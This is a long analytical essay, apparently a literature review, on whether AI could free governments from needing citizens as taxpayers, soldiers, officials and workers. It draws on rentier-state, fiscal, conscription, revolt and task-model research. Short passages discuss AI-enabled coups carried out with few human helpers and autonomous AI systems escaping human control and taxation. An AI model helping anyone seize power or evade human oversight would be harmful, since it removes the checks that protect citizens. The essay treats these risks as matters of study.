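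The argument depends more on its premise about work than the comparison with oil suggests. Drago and Laine ask why a government would tax its people when it can get money from the ground. One answer is that it could do both. If a school costs 10 and eventually adds 15 to tax revenue, it is worth building whether or not the government also has an oil field. Oil rulers who neglect their people must have other reasons. One may be that education and economic development can create opponents, as Eibl and Hertog suggest. AI would remove the return on investing in people only if it left them with little or nothing to earn. A state with huge AI revenues and a productive workforce would still gain by investing in that workforce.

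The argument is also weaker where people can vote. A government that loses its economic reason to care about people still has a political one, and Drago and Laine's sixth premise mainly concerns revolts. They accept that strong democratic institutions can break the curse and say that democracy is probably necessary to break it. Their prediction is therefore strongest for autocracies, while for democracies it depends on whether elections still constrain governments.

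### How AI income differs from oil income

Private firms earn AI income, whereas most oil states own their oil. This weakens the prediction that rulers will become independent of their people. Oil had no clear effect on democracy while foreign companies kept the rents, although oil income was also smaller then. Ross's review describes a study of five former Soviet republics, which found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Governments can tax private AI firms, and Drago and Laine expect them to, but a firm, unlike an oil field, can move at least some of its profits and operations abroad. A state that lived on a few such firms would have to bargain with them, much as medieval kings bargained with nobles. Ordinary people could still lose influence, but to the firms' owners rather than to the ruler.

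Much of the income will also arise abroad. A country that buys AI services from foreign firms receives no rent it could use to cut taxes, buy loyalty or pay for repression, so its government will still need whatever its people can pay. The rentier prediction is weaker for such countries, but the outlook for living standards may be worse. Oman's rulers had oil money to spend on clinics, whereas a government whose workers lose their jobs to foreign machines might lack the money to look after them, even if it wanted to.

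An AI company needs customers and suppliers of chips, electricity and buildings. Oil companies need customers and suppliers too, but an oil state sells mostly to foreigners, so its own people can be poor without affecting sales. A firm that sells to households or local businesses loses money when they cannot pay, which weakens the prediction while people make up a large part of the market. Drago and Laine reply that companies could trade with one another and with governments instead. People gain influence through suppliers only if those suppliers need human workers. If AI firms compete closely, prices will fall toward costs, and much of the expected rent will go to their customers or to the owners of scarce chips and land. An AI firm may then produce less surplus for a government or anyone else than an oil field of the same value.

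Some countries that receive AI income will be established democracies, which is the best reason to doubt that they will follow the oil autocracies. Research on oil has found little evidence that windfalls overturn secure democracies. But it covers governments that still needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it cannot show whether elections alone would be enough to keep a democracy secure. Windfalls can also change a democracy without ending it. All seven studies of local or regional windfalls in Ross's review found that the money helped incumbents stay in office, which could make elections less of a threat to them.

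Two other differences between oil and AI make the prediction stronger. First, oil runs out, and knowing this gives rulers some reason to develop other industries and the workers for them. When production declined in the 36 countries above, people gained some political ground. AI has no reserves to exhaust, so people could not count on a similar recovery. Second, oil income replaces people's taxes but not their work. People in an oil state can still run shops, join strikes and earn wages that a future government might tax. If AI took over most work, a government that lost its AI income would have few wages to tax.

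## What automation does to tax revenue and public budgets

Governments in rich countries get far more money from taxing work than from taxing company profits. In 2023, the latest year with a full breakdown, social security contributions and personal income tax together supplied about half of tax revenue in the average member of the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries. Corporate income tax supplied about an eighth (OECD, *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024*, 2025).

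| Share of tax revenue, 2023 | Personal income tax | Social contributions | Corporate income tax | Taxes on goods and services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 23.7% | 25.5% | 11.9% | 31.3% |
| United States | 40.0% | 23.5% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| Germany | 26.4% | 38.4% | 6.0% | 26.7% |
| Denmark | 57.2% | 0.2% | 8.4% | 28.2% |
| Norway | 23.0% | 22.2% | 28.8% | 23.0% |
| Colombia | 7.0% | 7.3% | 32.4% | 39.5% |

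Personal income tax also falls on dividends and interest, so these figures somewhat overstate what governments collect directly from wages. But households also pay much of the tax on goods and services out of their wages. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026) puts labor taxes at two-thirds of American federal revenue. Colombia already gets about a third of its revenue from companies, and Norway more than a quarter, for reasons unrelated to AI.

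### The budget equation

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modeled what automation does to a government that taxes labor more heavily than capital and funds schools and hospitals from taxes, as most European governments do. They start from an identity, which in simpler notation is

F = E − tL × S − tK × (1 − S) − tC × (1 − E) − R.

F is the primary deficit, which excludes interest on public debt. Like the other amounts in the equation, it is a share of value added, which is roughly everything the economy produces. E is spending on public services. S is the labor share, so tL × S is the revenue from taxing labor income at rate tL, and tK × (1 − S) is the revenue from taxing capital income at rate tK. tC is the tax rate on private consumption, which in this model is everything except public services. R is all other taxes minus cash benefits and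 other spending.

If tax rates and R stay the same, then

change in F = (1 + tC) × change in E − (tL − tK) × change in S.

Suppose the government taxes labor income at 40% and capital income at 20%, and the labor share falls from 60% to 55%. Revenue from the two taxes falls from 32% of value added (24 + 8) to 31% (22 + 9). The loss equals the 20-point gap between the rates times the 5-point fall in the labor share. But if the economy grew by 12% in the meantime, revenue rose from 32% to 34.7% of the original value added, and the deficit grows only if spending keeps pace with the economy.

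### Whether public services keep up with the economy

Bastani and colleagues applied the model to the 27 countries of the European Union, using data for 2023. Labor income made up 52% of value added and was taxed at 37%, while capital income was taxed at 19.6%. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of private-sector tasks and another 2.5% of public-service tasks, and each newly automated task at first costs 20% less. They compared a government that expands public services as richer households demand more of them with one that keeps their quantity fixed.

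| | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Growth in public services | 11.3% | 0% |
| Effect of the smaller tax base on the deficit | +0.79 points | +0.91 points |
| Effect of service spending on the deficit | +0.09 points | −2.45 points |
| Total change in the deficit | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |

Almost all of the increase in the deficit comes from the shift of income toward capital. Public services also become relatively more expensive, because they employ more people for each euro of output and automation raises wages by 2.8%. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, but here it adds less than a tenth of a point to the deficit. Automating public services as fast as the private sector doesn't help, and the deficit rises by 0.92 points. Services become cheaper, but the automation also adds to growth, which raises demand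 for them, and the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital.

An increase of 0.87 points is about two-thirds of the rise in age-related public spending that the EU expects between 2022 and 2070. The increase is largest in Slovakia, at 1.43 points, and smallest in Luxembourg, at 0.41. Most of the variation comes from the gap between the two tax rates, which is 29 points in Slovakia and 7 in Luxembourg. A country could therefore protect its budget by narrowing the gap.

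Governments could also choose a middle course, expanding services by 7.3% without changing the deficit. Bastani and colleagues do not predict what governments will do. The choice depends partly on how much influence citizens have, and a government that stopped listening to them might have a healthier budget than one that still did. If services stay fixed, the budget improves because schools and hospitals get nothing extra while private consumption grows by 17%. Cash benefits work the same way. If they only keep up with prices, their share of value added falls by about 2 points, more than enough to cover the 0.87-point gap, but the people who receive them fall behind everyone else.

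These results assume that everyone whose tasks are automated finds other work, so they leave out the cost of unemployment. They also assume that firms can rent as much capital as they like at a fixed world price, which is why wages rise. When Bastani and colleagues fixed the amount of capital instead, wages fell, and the deficit moved in the same directions as before but by less.

### When foreigners own the machines

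The scenarios so far assume that residents own all the capital. If foreign investors instead pay for all the machines that automation adds, they spend the income from those machines abroad, and the country collects no consumption tax on it. If the country taxes only its residents' capital income, it loses that revenue as well. In the same EU scenario, the deficit then rises by 2.9 points whether services follow demand or stay fixed. Fixing services now barely reduces the deficit, because residents' incomes grow only through wages and they demand few extra services. Taxing capital income where the machines operate reduces the increase to 0.8 points if services follow demand and 0.2 if they stay fixed.

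That remedy may not work for AI, because its owner can earn much of its income by charging a fee for a model developed in another country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy that imports its AI. In that economy, taxes on corporate profits, robots, computing and tokens collected little of this fee. A tax on AI revenue earned in the country collected more, as did a withholding tax on the fee when it was paid abroad. The model rests on many assumptions, including that the fee is worth about an eighth of output.

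### How far labor income would have to fall

Bastani and colleagues considered moderate automation, while Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider what would happen if machines could do virtually all valuable work. They expect the tax base to erode in two stages. In the first, a "post-labor economy," people earn little from work but still account for most consumption, so governments can tax what they buy. In the second, an economy centered on artificial general intelligence (AGI), autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, and human consumption also becomes too small a tax base.

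Under Korinek and Lockwood's assumptions, the most a government can raise from labor taxes, as a share of output, is

S / (1 + εS),

where S is the labor share and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the labor share is 60%, 18% when it is 20%, and just under 5% when it is 5%. Taxes in the average OECD country came to 34.1% of gross domestic product in 2024. A government could not raise that much from labor alone once the labor share fell below about 41%. Even the 46% would require a tax rate of 77%, so in practice the limit would come sooner.

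Workers' total income can hold steady even if their share of the economy shrinks. If the economy triples while the labor share falls from 60% to 20%, workers together earn the same amount as before. The economist Matthew Weinzierl commented on an earlier draft of Korinek and Lockwood's paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. In Weinzierl (2025), *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, he argues that labor income might not fall if output booms and people still find valuable work, although he too expects governments to rely more on consumption taxes. Korinek and Lockwood accept that labor income could rise or fall.

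Long (2026) thinks the concern about tax revenue is overstated. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Long calculates that the US labor share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in one year, and to about 21% by the tenth year, to reduce tax revenue below its starting level. Long finds this implausible because the share has been stable since the 1950s.

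The calculation appears to count inflation as growth, since its figures imply that the economy grows by about 4.5% a year, roughly twice the real American rate of the past two decades. With real growth of 2%, a labor share of about 39% in the tenth year would be enough to reduce real revenue. But Long also counts no extra tax from the capital income that replaces wages, which exaggerates the loss. A larger problem is that Long compares revenue only with its past level, while in the European model the deficit grows even though revenue rises. Long is probably right that total revenue is unlikely to collapse as long as most displaced workers find new jobs, as they did after earlier technologies. But if AI could do nearly all work, there would no longer be reason to expect them to.

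Near-term estimates differ on whether AI will raise or lower tax revenue. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to American federal revenue by 2030, though a shift toward capital income would reduce the gain. In the nonprofit Windfall Trust's worst case, rich countries' tax revenue falls by 15%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

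### Taxes on consumption, robots, computing and tokens

Korinek and Lockwood recommend that a post-labor economy rely mainly on consumption taxes. People pay these when they spend, whether the money came from wages, dividends or an inheritance. A constant consumption tax therefore works like a tax on labor income combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth, and it does not penalize saving. They roughly estimate that a 37.5% consumption tax would raise as much as all current American taxes. Weinzierl does not think such a change would be radical, since most rich countries already have a value-added tax.

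Many politicians would rather tax AI directly. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists charges on data centers, chips, data, AI companies and employers that automate. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes as apparently the first of its kind in the United States. A bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, to pay for work such as construction and child care.

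Korinek and Lockwood distinguish taxes on equipment from taxes on final use. Equipment taxes might include an annual charge on each robot (a robot tax) or a charge on computing hardware (a compute tax). Because these taxes make investment more expensive, Korinek and Lockwood would use them mainly in an AGI economy. A robot tax also requires defining a robot. South Korea's policy, often called the first robot tax, avoided this problem because it changed a tax credit for investing in automation.

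*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax, which would add a percentage to what customers are billed for AI tokens. It acts as a consumption tax if only final consumers pay it. Governments would collect the tax where customers use the model, so countries that import AI would get some revenue. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts.

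Critics whom Wossnig cites object that a token is not a unit of value and that AI companies can change how they count tokens. They add that prices per token have been falling about 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge per token would soon be either crippling or trivial. A tax set as a percentage of the bill avoids most of these problems. However, Irwin and colleagues would exempt business use, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its clerks with AI would then pay no token tax on that AI. The tax might raise money from people who chat with AI at home, but it would be a poor replacement for the clerks' payroll taxes.

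### Taxing autonomous AI as a harvest

Consumption taxes raise little if AI systems reinvest most of what they produce or use it for their own ends. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) notes that it makes no difference to a country's residents whether the gains go to foreign owners or to autonomous AI.

Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing such an AI as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much to take each year from a forest that is still growing. In their model, an AI owns all the capital, K. After a year of production and its own untaxed spending, it has G × K left. The government takes a fraction t for people to consume, and the rest becomes next year's capital. Counting the first harvest as year 0, people in year n consume

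t × (1 − t)^n × G^(n+1) × K.

A higher t gives people more at first but slows the growth of everything they could take later. Let β be the weight people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's, and suppose that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The tax rate that maximizes their total well-being over time is then

t = 1 − β.

With β at 0.96, the best tax rate is 4% of the AI's entire remaining wealth each year. If K is 100 and G is 1.2, the AI has 120 left, people receive 4.8, and the other 115.2 continues to grow. The tax takes nearly a quarter of the year's gain of 20. If people care more about evening out consumption over time, they should take more now, since growth will make them much richer later. In Korinek and Lockwood's example of this, the best rate is about 11%, and people receive about 13 in the first year.

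The AI's goals affect how much is left to tax but not the best tax rate. This result assumes that the AI spends the same fraction of its resources whatever the tax rate and cannot move or hide its capital. More basically, the formula assumes that the government has the power to collect the tax, which Weinzierl questions. If people still control the AI, they can tax its owners much as governments already tax profits and dividends. If they do not, he asks why the AI would "allow" them to tax it at all.

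### Raising money without needing people

Most of this research concerns whether a state can still raise money, not whether it still needs people to do so. A country that can tax AI owners, or the income they earn there, probably can still raise money. But a state that lived on a harvest tax would need its taxpayers as little as an oil state does.

Consumption taxes make it hard to see who is a net source of revenue. Suppose a government pays a woman without a job 100 a month, and she spends it all, including 20 in consumption tax. She appears in official statistics as a source of revenue, but the state has spent a net 80 on her, using money from somebody else, and would save that 80 if she refused the payment and bought nothing. A worker who pays the same 20 out of wages from a private employer leaves the state 20 better off, which gives him some bargaining power. Many pensioners are already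 in the woman's position, but governments still court them because they vote.

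## Soldiers, police and officials who can refuse

A government that can raise money without its people still needs people to fight its wars, arrest its opponents and decide who gets a pension. These people can refuse, do the job badly or change sides, and the rest of the population can rise up in numbers too large for them to control. Rentier states depend on people in this way too, because they still need soldiers, even if oil money pays for them. As Kulveit and colleagues note, even a totalitarian state needs human agents to staff its security services.

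Rulers have long looked for substitutes for native soldiers. By one estimate, foreigners made up more than four-fifths of the forces under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War. But foreign soldiers can still desert or mutiny, so a machine that obeyed every order would be a more complete substitute.

### Conscripts, the vote and taxes on the rich

Tilly thought that rulers had to bargain with their subjects for soldiers as well as for taxes. A government can conscript a man more easily than it can make him fight well, and Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni built a theory on this in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008). They argue that a mass army is effective only if its conscripts fight hard, so an oligarchy that needs one may have to promise them a larger share of the country's income. If the conscripts doubt that the promise will outlast the war, the oligarchy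 may have to give them the vote as well.

Several reforms fit this account. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, and the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men too young to vote. *Martial origins of democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues) tested the link across countries and found that conscription made men more likely to gain the vote, but only in wartime. Conscription had no other connection with democratization and did not protect countries from coups. Conscripts apparently gained influence when the state was at war and needed them.

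War also changed who paid taxes. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2016) found that between 1913 and 1920 the average top income tax rate rose from 4% to 63% in countries that mobilized for the First World War, and from 10% to 17% in countries that did not. Democracy does not explain the difference, since in 1900 the rich countries where all men could vote had lower top rates, on average, than those where they could not. *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, which covers inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000, also attributes high rates to mass mobilization rather than wider suffrage.

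Scheve and Stasavage think the war changed people's beliefs about fairness. The state conscripted young men while owners of capital stayed home and profited from wartime demand, so people called for a "conscription of wealth". In the British Parliament, arguments that taxes should compensate for unequal treatment by the state rose from less than 6% of claims about tax fairness before the war to 62% during it.

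Hemel, in *Taxation as Compensation*, doubts that taxes on the rich rose because the arguments for them improved. The sacrifice of young men would justify higher taxes on everyone at home, not only the rich. The top American rate also stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70% just as more troops were going to Vietnam. Hemel suggests that ordinary people had more bargaining power, because armies needed huge numbers of able young men and the rich could not supply them. Hemel admits that this does not explain the decades of high peacetime rates either. But Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it, which suggests that power mattered as well as persuasion.

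### Why armies grew and then shrank

Before railroads, an army had to carry its supplies or take food from the land around it. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage argue that railroads removed this limit and made armies of millions possible. Missiles and other precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful.

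They tested this with data on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, looking only at years when a country was at war. After 1859, when France first made major use of railroads in a war, armies were about 2 million men larger on average. The share of the population under arms, which had averaged 1.6% in the eighteenth century, rose by 2.1 percentage points. After 1970, around the time that effective cruise missiles became available, the share fell by 2 points. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with creating the mass army, made no detectable difference.

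The evidence on railroads is stronger than the evidence on missiles, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and acquired cruise missiles alongside nuclear weapons and many other technologies. The mass army may also not be obsolete. Russia had cruise missiles and nuclear weapons, yet it called up about 300,000 reservists for the war in Ukraine in September 2022.

Compulsory service has nevertheless declined considerably since 1970, as *Explaining the worldwide decline in the length of mandatory military service, 1970–2010* documents. Democracy did not decline with it, as it should have if governments had let people vote only because they needed conscripts. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took back the vote. Many other countries became democracies in the 1980s and 1990s, while conscription was declining. Taxes on the rich did fall,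 as Scheve and Stasavage's theory predicts. The top American income tax rate went from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. The vote therefore seems to survive the loss of one need that helped create it, though all these governments still needed workers, taxpayers and police.

### The threat of revolt

People who do not serve the state can still threaten to overthrow it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that this threat was the main reason poorer people gained the vote in nineteenth-century Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. They wanted to explain why an elite would extend the vote to poorer people when it could offer them money instead.

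In a simplified version of their model, a share s of the population is poor, the average income is Y and each poor person has an income of y. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy. The poor divide the surviving fraction, m, among themselves. They gain by revolting if

mY / s > y.

Suppose that 80% of people are poor, with a yearly income of 4 each, and that the average income is 10. The rich then have 34 each. If half the economy would survive a revolt and the poor would share what was left, each would get 0.5 × 10 / 0.8, or 6.25, which is more than 4. Suppose also that the elite can tax incomes at up to 50% before people move their money out of reach. If the elite taxes everyone at 50% and shares the proceeds equally among everyone, each poor person has 7, which is more than they would get by revolting.

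The difficulty is that the poor can only revolt in some years, for instance when they are organized or the state is weak. In other years the elite has no reason to pay. Let q be the chance that any given year is one in which they could revolt. A poor person who accepts the money has 7 this year but can expect only 4 + 3q in each later year. If next year's income matters 0.9 times as much to her as this year's, the offer is worth the same to her as a steady income of

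0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × (4 + 3q) = 4.3 + 2.7q.

This exceeds 6.25 only if q is above about 0.72. If the threat returns less often than that, the poor will not trust the elite to keep paying, and they will revolt unless the elite gives them the vote. Voters can then set the tax, even in years when revolt is not a threat.

In the model, a poor population that is always ready to revolt is therefore less likely to win the vote, because the constant threat makes the elite's promise of money believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

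In this example, better repression would not help the elite if it only reduced q from 0.8 to 0.5, because the elite would then have to give up power instead of paying for peace. But if surveillance and weapons made revolt so destructive that m never rose above 0.32, the poor would never gain by revolting and the elite would not have to offer them anything.

Two assumptions limit how far the model applies. It treats the poor as a single player, on the grounds that rebels could deny the spoils to anyone who stayed home. Real rebels must overcome the temptation to let others take the risk. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away once the poor have it. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this by arguing that excluding people is difficult once they have formed parties. They may be right, but because of this assumption the model cannot predict whether an existing democracy would survive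 if revolt became impossible.

### Testing the revolt theory

The British prime minister Lord Grey said of his 1831 reform bill, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied whether fear of revolution drove reform across Europe from 1820 to 1938. They measured the threat by counting revolutionary events in other countries, which would have alarmed a country's rulers but were not caused by its own politics. Riots at home are a poor measure because the same political conflicts may cause both riots and reform.

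In 12 western European countries, one more revolutionary event abroad initially widened the franchise by just under 2 percentage points, after accounting for income, education, urbanization, war and other factors. Events closer to a country had larger effects. Aidt and Jensen put the long-run effect at about 33 points, because changes in the franchise tended to persist. In this kind of model, however, that figure is the effect of an extra revolution every year, not a single one. Foreign revolutions may have inspired reformers as well as frightened rulers, and the test cannot fully separate the two effects, but it is still good evidence that unrest helped to win the vote.

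It is less clear what poorer voters then gained. Acemoglu and Robinson note that British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927, but that period includes the First World War. Scheve and Stasavage found that top tax rates did not rise immediately after any of the reforms that widened the British electorate. But governments can redistribute income without high top rates, for example by spending more on schools.

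### When the security forces refuse

A revolt rarely succeeds if soldiers and police are willing to crush it. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces refused orders or changed sides. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that large peaceful crowds encourage this, partly because soldiers and police are more likely to know people in them. Some of the causation may run the other way, since a soldier has more reason to abandon a government that already seems to be falling.

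A government can often replace one person who refuses. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities arrested him, and the army went ahead under other commanders. Refusal works when it spreads faster than a government can find substitutes, but a government with automated forces would not need to find any.

Protest had become less successful before AI could have contributed much to the decline. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, and only 8% of violent ones. One likely reason is that campaigns had become smaller. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Campaigns also relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes, which deprive a government of something it needs.

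### What officials decide for themselves

Most people deal with the state through a teacher, a police officer or a clerk, workers the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argued that their decisions effectively become government policy, because they have to apply general rules to particular people with too little time and money. An officer can let a driver off with a warning, and a caseworker can accept a late form from somebody who has been in the hospital. The same discretion allows prejudice, favoritism and bribery, all of which automation could reduce. AI officials whose superiors could control them would also not build up independent power or defy orders out of conviction, according to Kulveit and colleagues, though rulers may value that obedience more than citizens do.

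Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software that calculated false debts for some welfare recipients. The software compared the earnings recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. Where it lacked details of fortnightly earnings, it spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in six months of work and properly claimed benefits for the other six. The software would treat him as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when he had no job, and would send him a demand to repay benefits.

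Officials had previously checked such discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove they did not owe the money. The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Some staff warned that the debts were wrong, but the system could now issue them without their agreement. The software did only simple arithmetic, and people at the top decided to remove the checks. More capable AI might have avoided the error, but it would not have stopped superiors from ignoring the staff's objections.

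### What AI has changed so far

China provides the best evidence on whether AI helps a government control protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with police contracts for facial recognition. After more unrest, local police bought more of the technology in the next quarter, as well as more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

Police bought the technology where they expected trouble, which made it harder to tell whether it worked. Some weather makes protest more likely, so Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest such weather produced in places with more and less facial recognition. Where police had accumulated one standard deviation more of it, the effect of the weather was about a quarter smaller. Where they had more of both facial recognition and cameras, the effect was about half as large. Cameras alone made no difference, and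 neither did AI bought by other government departments. These results make it less likely that the weather had a smaller effect just because places with more police AI were better governed.

A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were also hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The technology seems to have replaced some of the people who might have refused an order, although the study does not measure whether anyone became less likely to refuse. Police contracts that followed unrest also helped to fund the technology that made later protest harder. Two years after its first contract with police in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software, including commercial products.

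Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They used random variation in the weather, but police chose where to install the technology, so some other difference between places could explain part of the result. The study also looks at local unrest, not attempts to overthrow the government.

Weapons have also become more automated, though less than the term "autonomous" implies. By 2025 both sides in Ukraine were using attack drones that could steer themselves over the last stretch to a target a pilot had chosen, even if jamming cut the radio link. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported an assault near Lyptsi with only drones and ground robots at the front. People still planned the attack and controlled the machines from a distance. These weapons move soldiers out of danger and may reduce the number a government needs, but their operators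 can still refuse orders, just as infantrymen can. That check would disappear only if machines also chose their targets and carried out whole operations.

### Seizing a state with few helpers

A coup is an illegal seizure of the state by a small group. The plotters normally need many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or expose the plan. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of those soldiers and officials. They think that heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that even established democracies could be at risk.

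The argument assumes that AI will surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and that a few people could control such systems without others noticing or having comparable systems of their own. No coup of this kind has happened, so the argument rests on what the technology might be able to do. Keeping people in the armed forces does not always protect democracy either, since Chile's army overthrew an elected president in 1973. Developers could design military AI to refuse illegal orders, but somebody would have to make sure that the people in charge could not change the design.

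A ruler who used machines would still depend on the people who operate and repair them and on those who supply chips, fuel and electricity. This group may be much smaller than an army, but its members would be hard to replace and could have a lot of bargaining power. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze American military drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, but the military continued the project with other contractors.

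The need for maintenance would also restrain a long dictatorship more than a quick coup. A store of spare parts could help plotters hold out without workers' cooperation, as the coal stockpile helped Thatcher's government hold out during the miners' strike. If they could take control within days, it would hardly matter that their drones would break down within months, since by then most people might be obeying the new government. To rule indefinitely without people's cooperation, they would need machines that could also repair, supply and replace one another.

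## How employers' need for workers affects wages, schooling and bargaining power

Few people serve as soldiers or officials, but most adults work for somebody at some point. An employer who needs workers has to pay enough to keep them, and may also have reason to train them and listen to their complaints. Economists often analyze how machines change this need by using the task model, which treats production as a set of tasks.

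### How automation divides income

Bastani and colleagues use a simple version of the model in their budget estimates. Only people can do some tasks, while machines can also do the rest, more cheaply. Firms spend the same amount on every task. If a task becomes half as expensive, they buy twice as much of it. When machines do a fraction a of the tasks, a fraction a of all spending therefore goes to the machines' owners, and workers get the remainder:

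labor share = 1 − a.

If the economy produces Y with L workers, the average wage is

w = (1 − a) × Y / L.

Suppose 100 workers produce 1,000 and machines do 40% of the tasks. Workers receive 60% of output, or 6 each. Machines then take over another 10% of the tasks, and the labor share falls to 50%. If output stayed at 1,000, the wage would fall to 5. If output rose to 1,200, the wage would still be 6, and if it rose to 1,500, the wage would rise to 7.5 despite the smaller labor share.

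Wages can therefore rise while the labor share falls, but this becomes harder as fewer tasks are left for people. When automation rises from 40% to 50%, output must grow by 20% to keep wages level. Output must double when automation rises from 90% to 95%, and grow fivefold when it rises from 95% to 99%.

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect. In the example, it cuts the wage from 6 to 5. The productivity effect is the gain from producing more at lower cost, which raises demand for the work people still do. This gain can be small, as when a self-checkout machine that is barely cheaper than a cashier displaces the cashier without making anyone much richer. The new-task effect, which they call reinstatement, occurs when new work arises for people. If machines take 10 of the 60 human tasks in an economy with 100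 tasks, and then 25 new tasks appear that only people can do, people have 75 of 125 tasks and the labor share returns to 60%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement by automation reduced American demand for labor by about 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks added 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and new tasks added only 0.35%. They inferred these figures from changes in the labor share within industries, so they may have counted other causes, such as growing market power, as automation. If the estimates are right, new tasks offset nearly all of the displacement for four decades and then only half of it, and this change began well before modern AI.

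### When wages rise and then collapse

New kinds of work may not protect people from AI as they did from earlier machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description, such as recognizing the expression on a student's face. They argue that new jobs only recombine these tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, reads, judges and rewrites text, all of which people did before language models existed. They rank the tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. If human work has a maximum complexity, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, machines will eventually be able to do all of it.

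They also assume that firms cannot easily make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. When machines make some tasks plentiful, spending shifts toward the tasks that only people can do, and the labor share at first stays above 1 − a. In one version of their model, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output is

Y = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L),

where L is the number of workers, K is the number of people whose work the machines could do, and a is now the fraction of tasks that machines are able to do. The formula holds until a reaches K / (K + L), after which output is K + L. The table shows the results for 100 workers and enough machines to do the work of 300. The wage is what one more worker would add to output.

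| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 171 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 300 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 70% | 395 | 1.40 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 400 | 1.00 | 25% |

Automation makes workers more valuable until it covers 50% of tasks, because human work is the bottleneck. After that, workers compete for too few remaining tasks. At 75%, a worker adds no more than a machine does, although a quarter of the tasks still require people. Wages can therefore collapse long before machines can do everything.

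Investment in machines can delay the collapse in wages. If K triples to 900, the wage at 75% automation is 4 instead of 1, and it does not fall to 1 until automation reaches 90%. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages rise in Bastani and colleagues' main model because firms can always rent more capital. Once machines can do every task, however, the wage in this example is 1 no matter how many machines there are, so further investment raises output but not pay.

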